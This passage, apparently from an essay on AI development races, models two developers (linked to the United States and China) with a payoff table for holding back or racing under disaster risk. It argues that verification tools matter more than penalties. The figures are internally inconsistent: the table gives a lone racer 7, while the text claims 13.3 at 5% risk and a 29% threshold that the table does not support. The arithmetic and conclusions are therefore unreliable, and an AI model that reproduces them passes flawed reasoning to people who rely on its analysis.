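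The danger that worries the signers could make cooperation easier than in the original game. Suppose that if either developer races ahead, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The expected payoffs are then half as large unless both hold back:

| | Competitor holds back | Competitor races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer holds back | 10 | 2 |
| Developer races | 7 | 3.5 |

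Each developer now does best to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Each needs good evidence that the other has stopped, but neither needs the threat of a penalty. This is true whenever the chance of disaster is above about 29%, where a lone racer's expected payoff falls below 10. A developer who thinks the risk is 5% still expects 13.3 from racing alone, so she would need a penalty as well. No authority above the United States and China could impose one on both.

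Tools for checking what other developers are doing would be useful even without a treaty that punishes cheating. Conditional promises wouldn't be enough on their own, because two developers could each promise to pause if the other did, and both could keep their word without either pausing.
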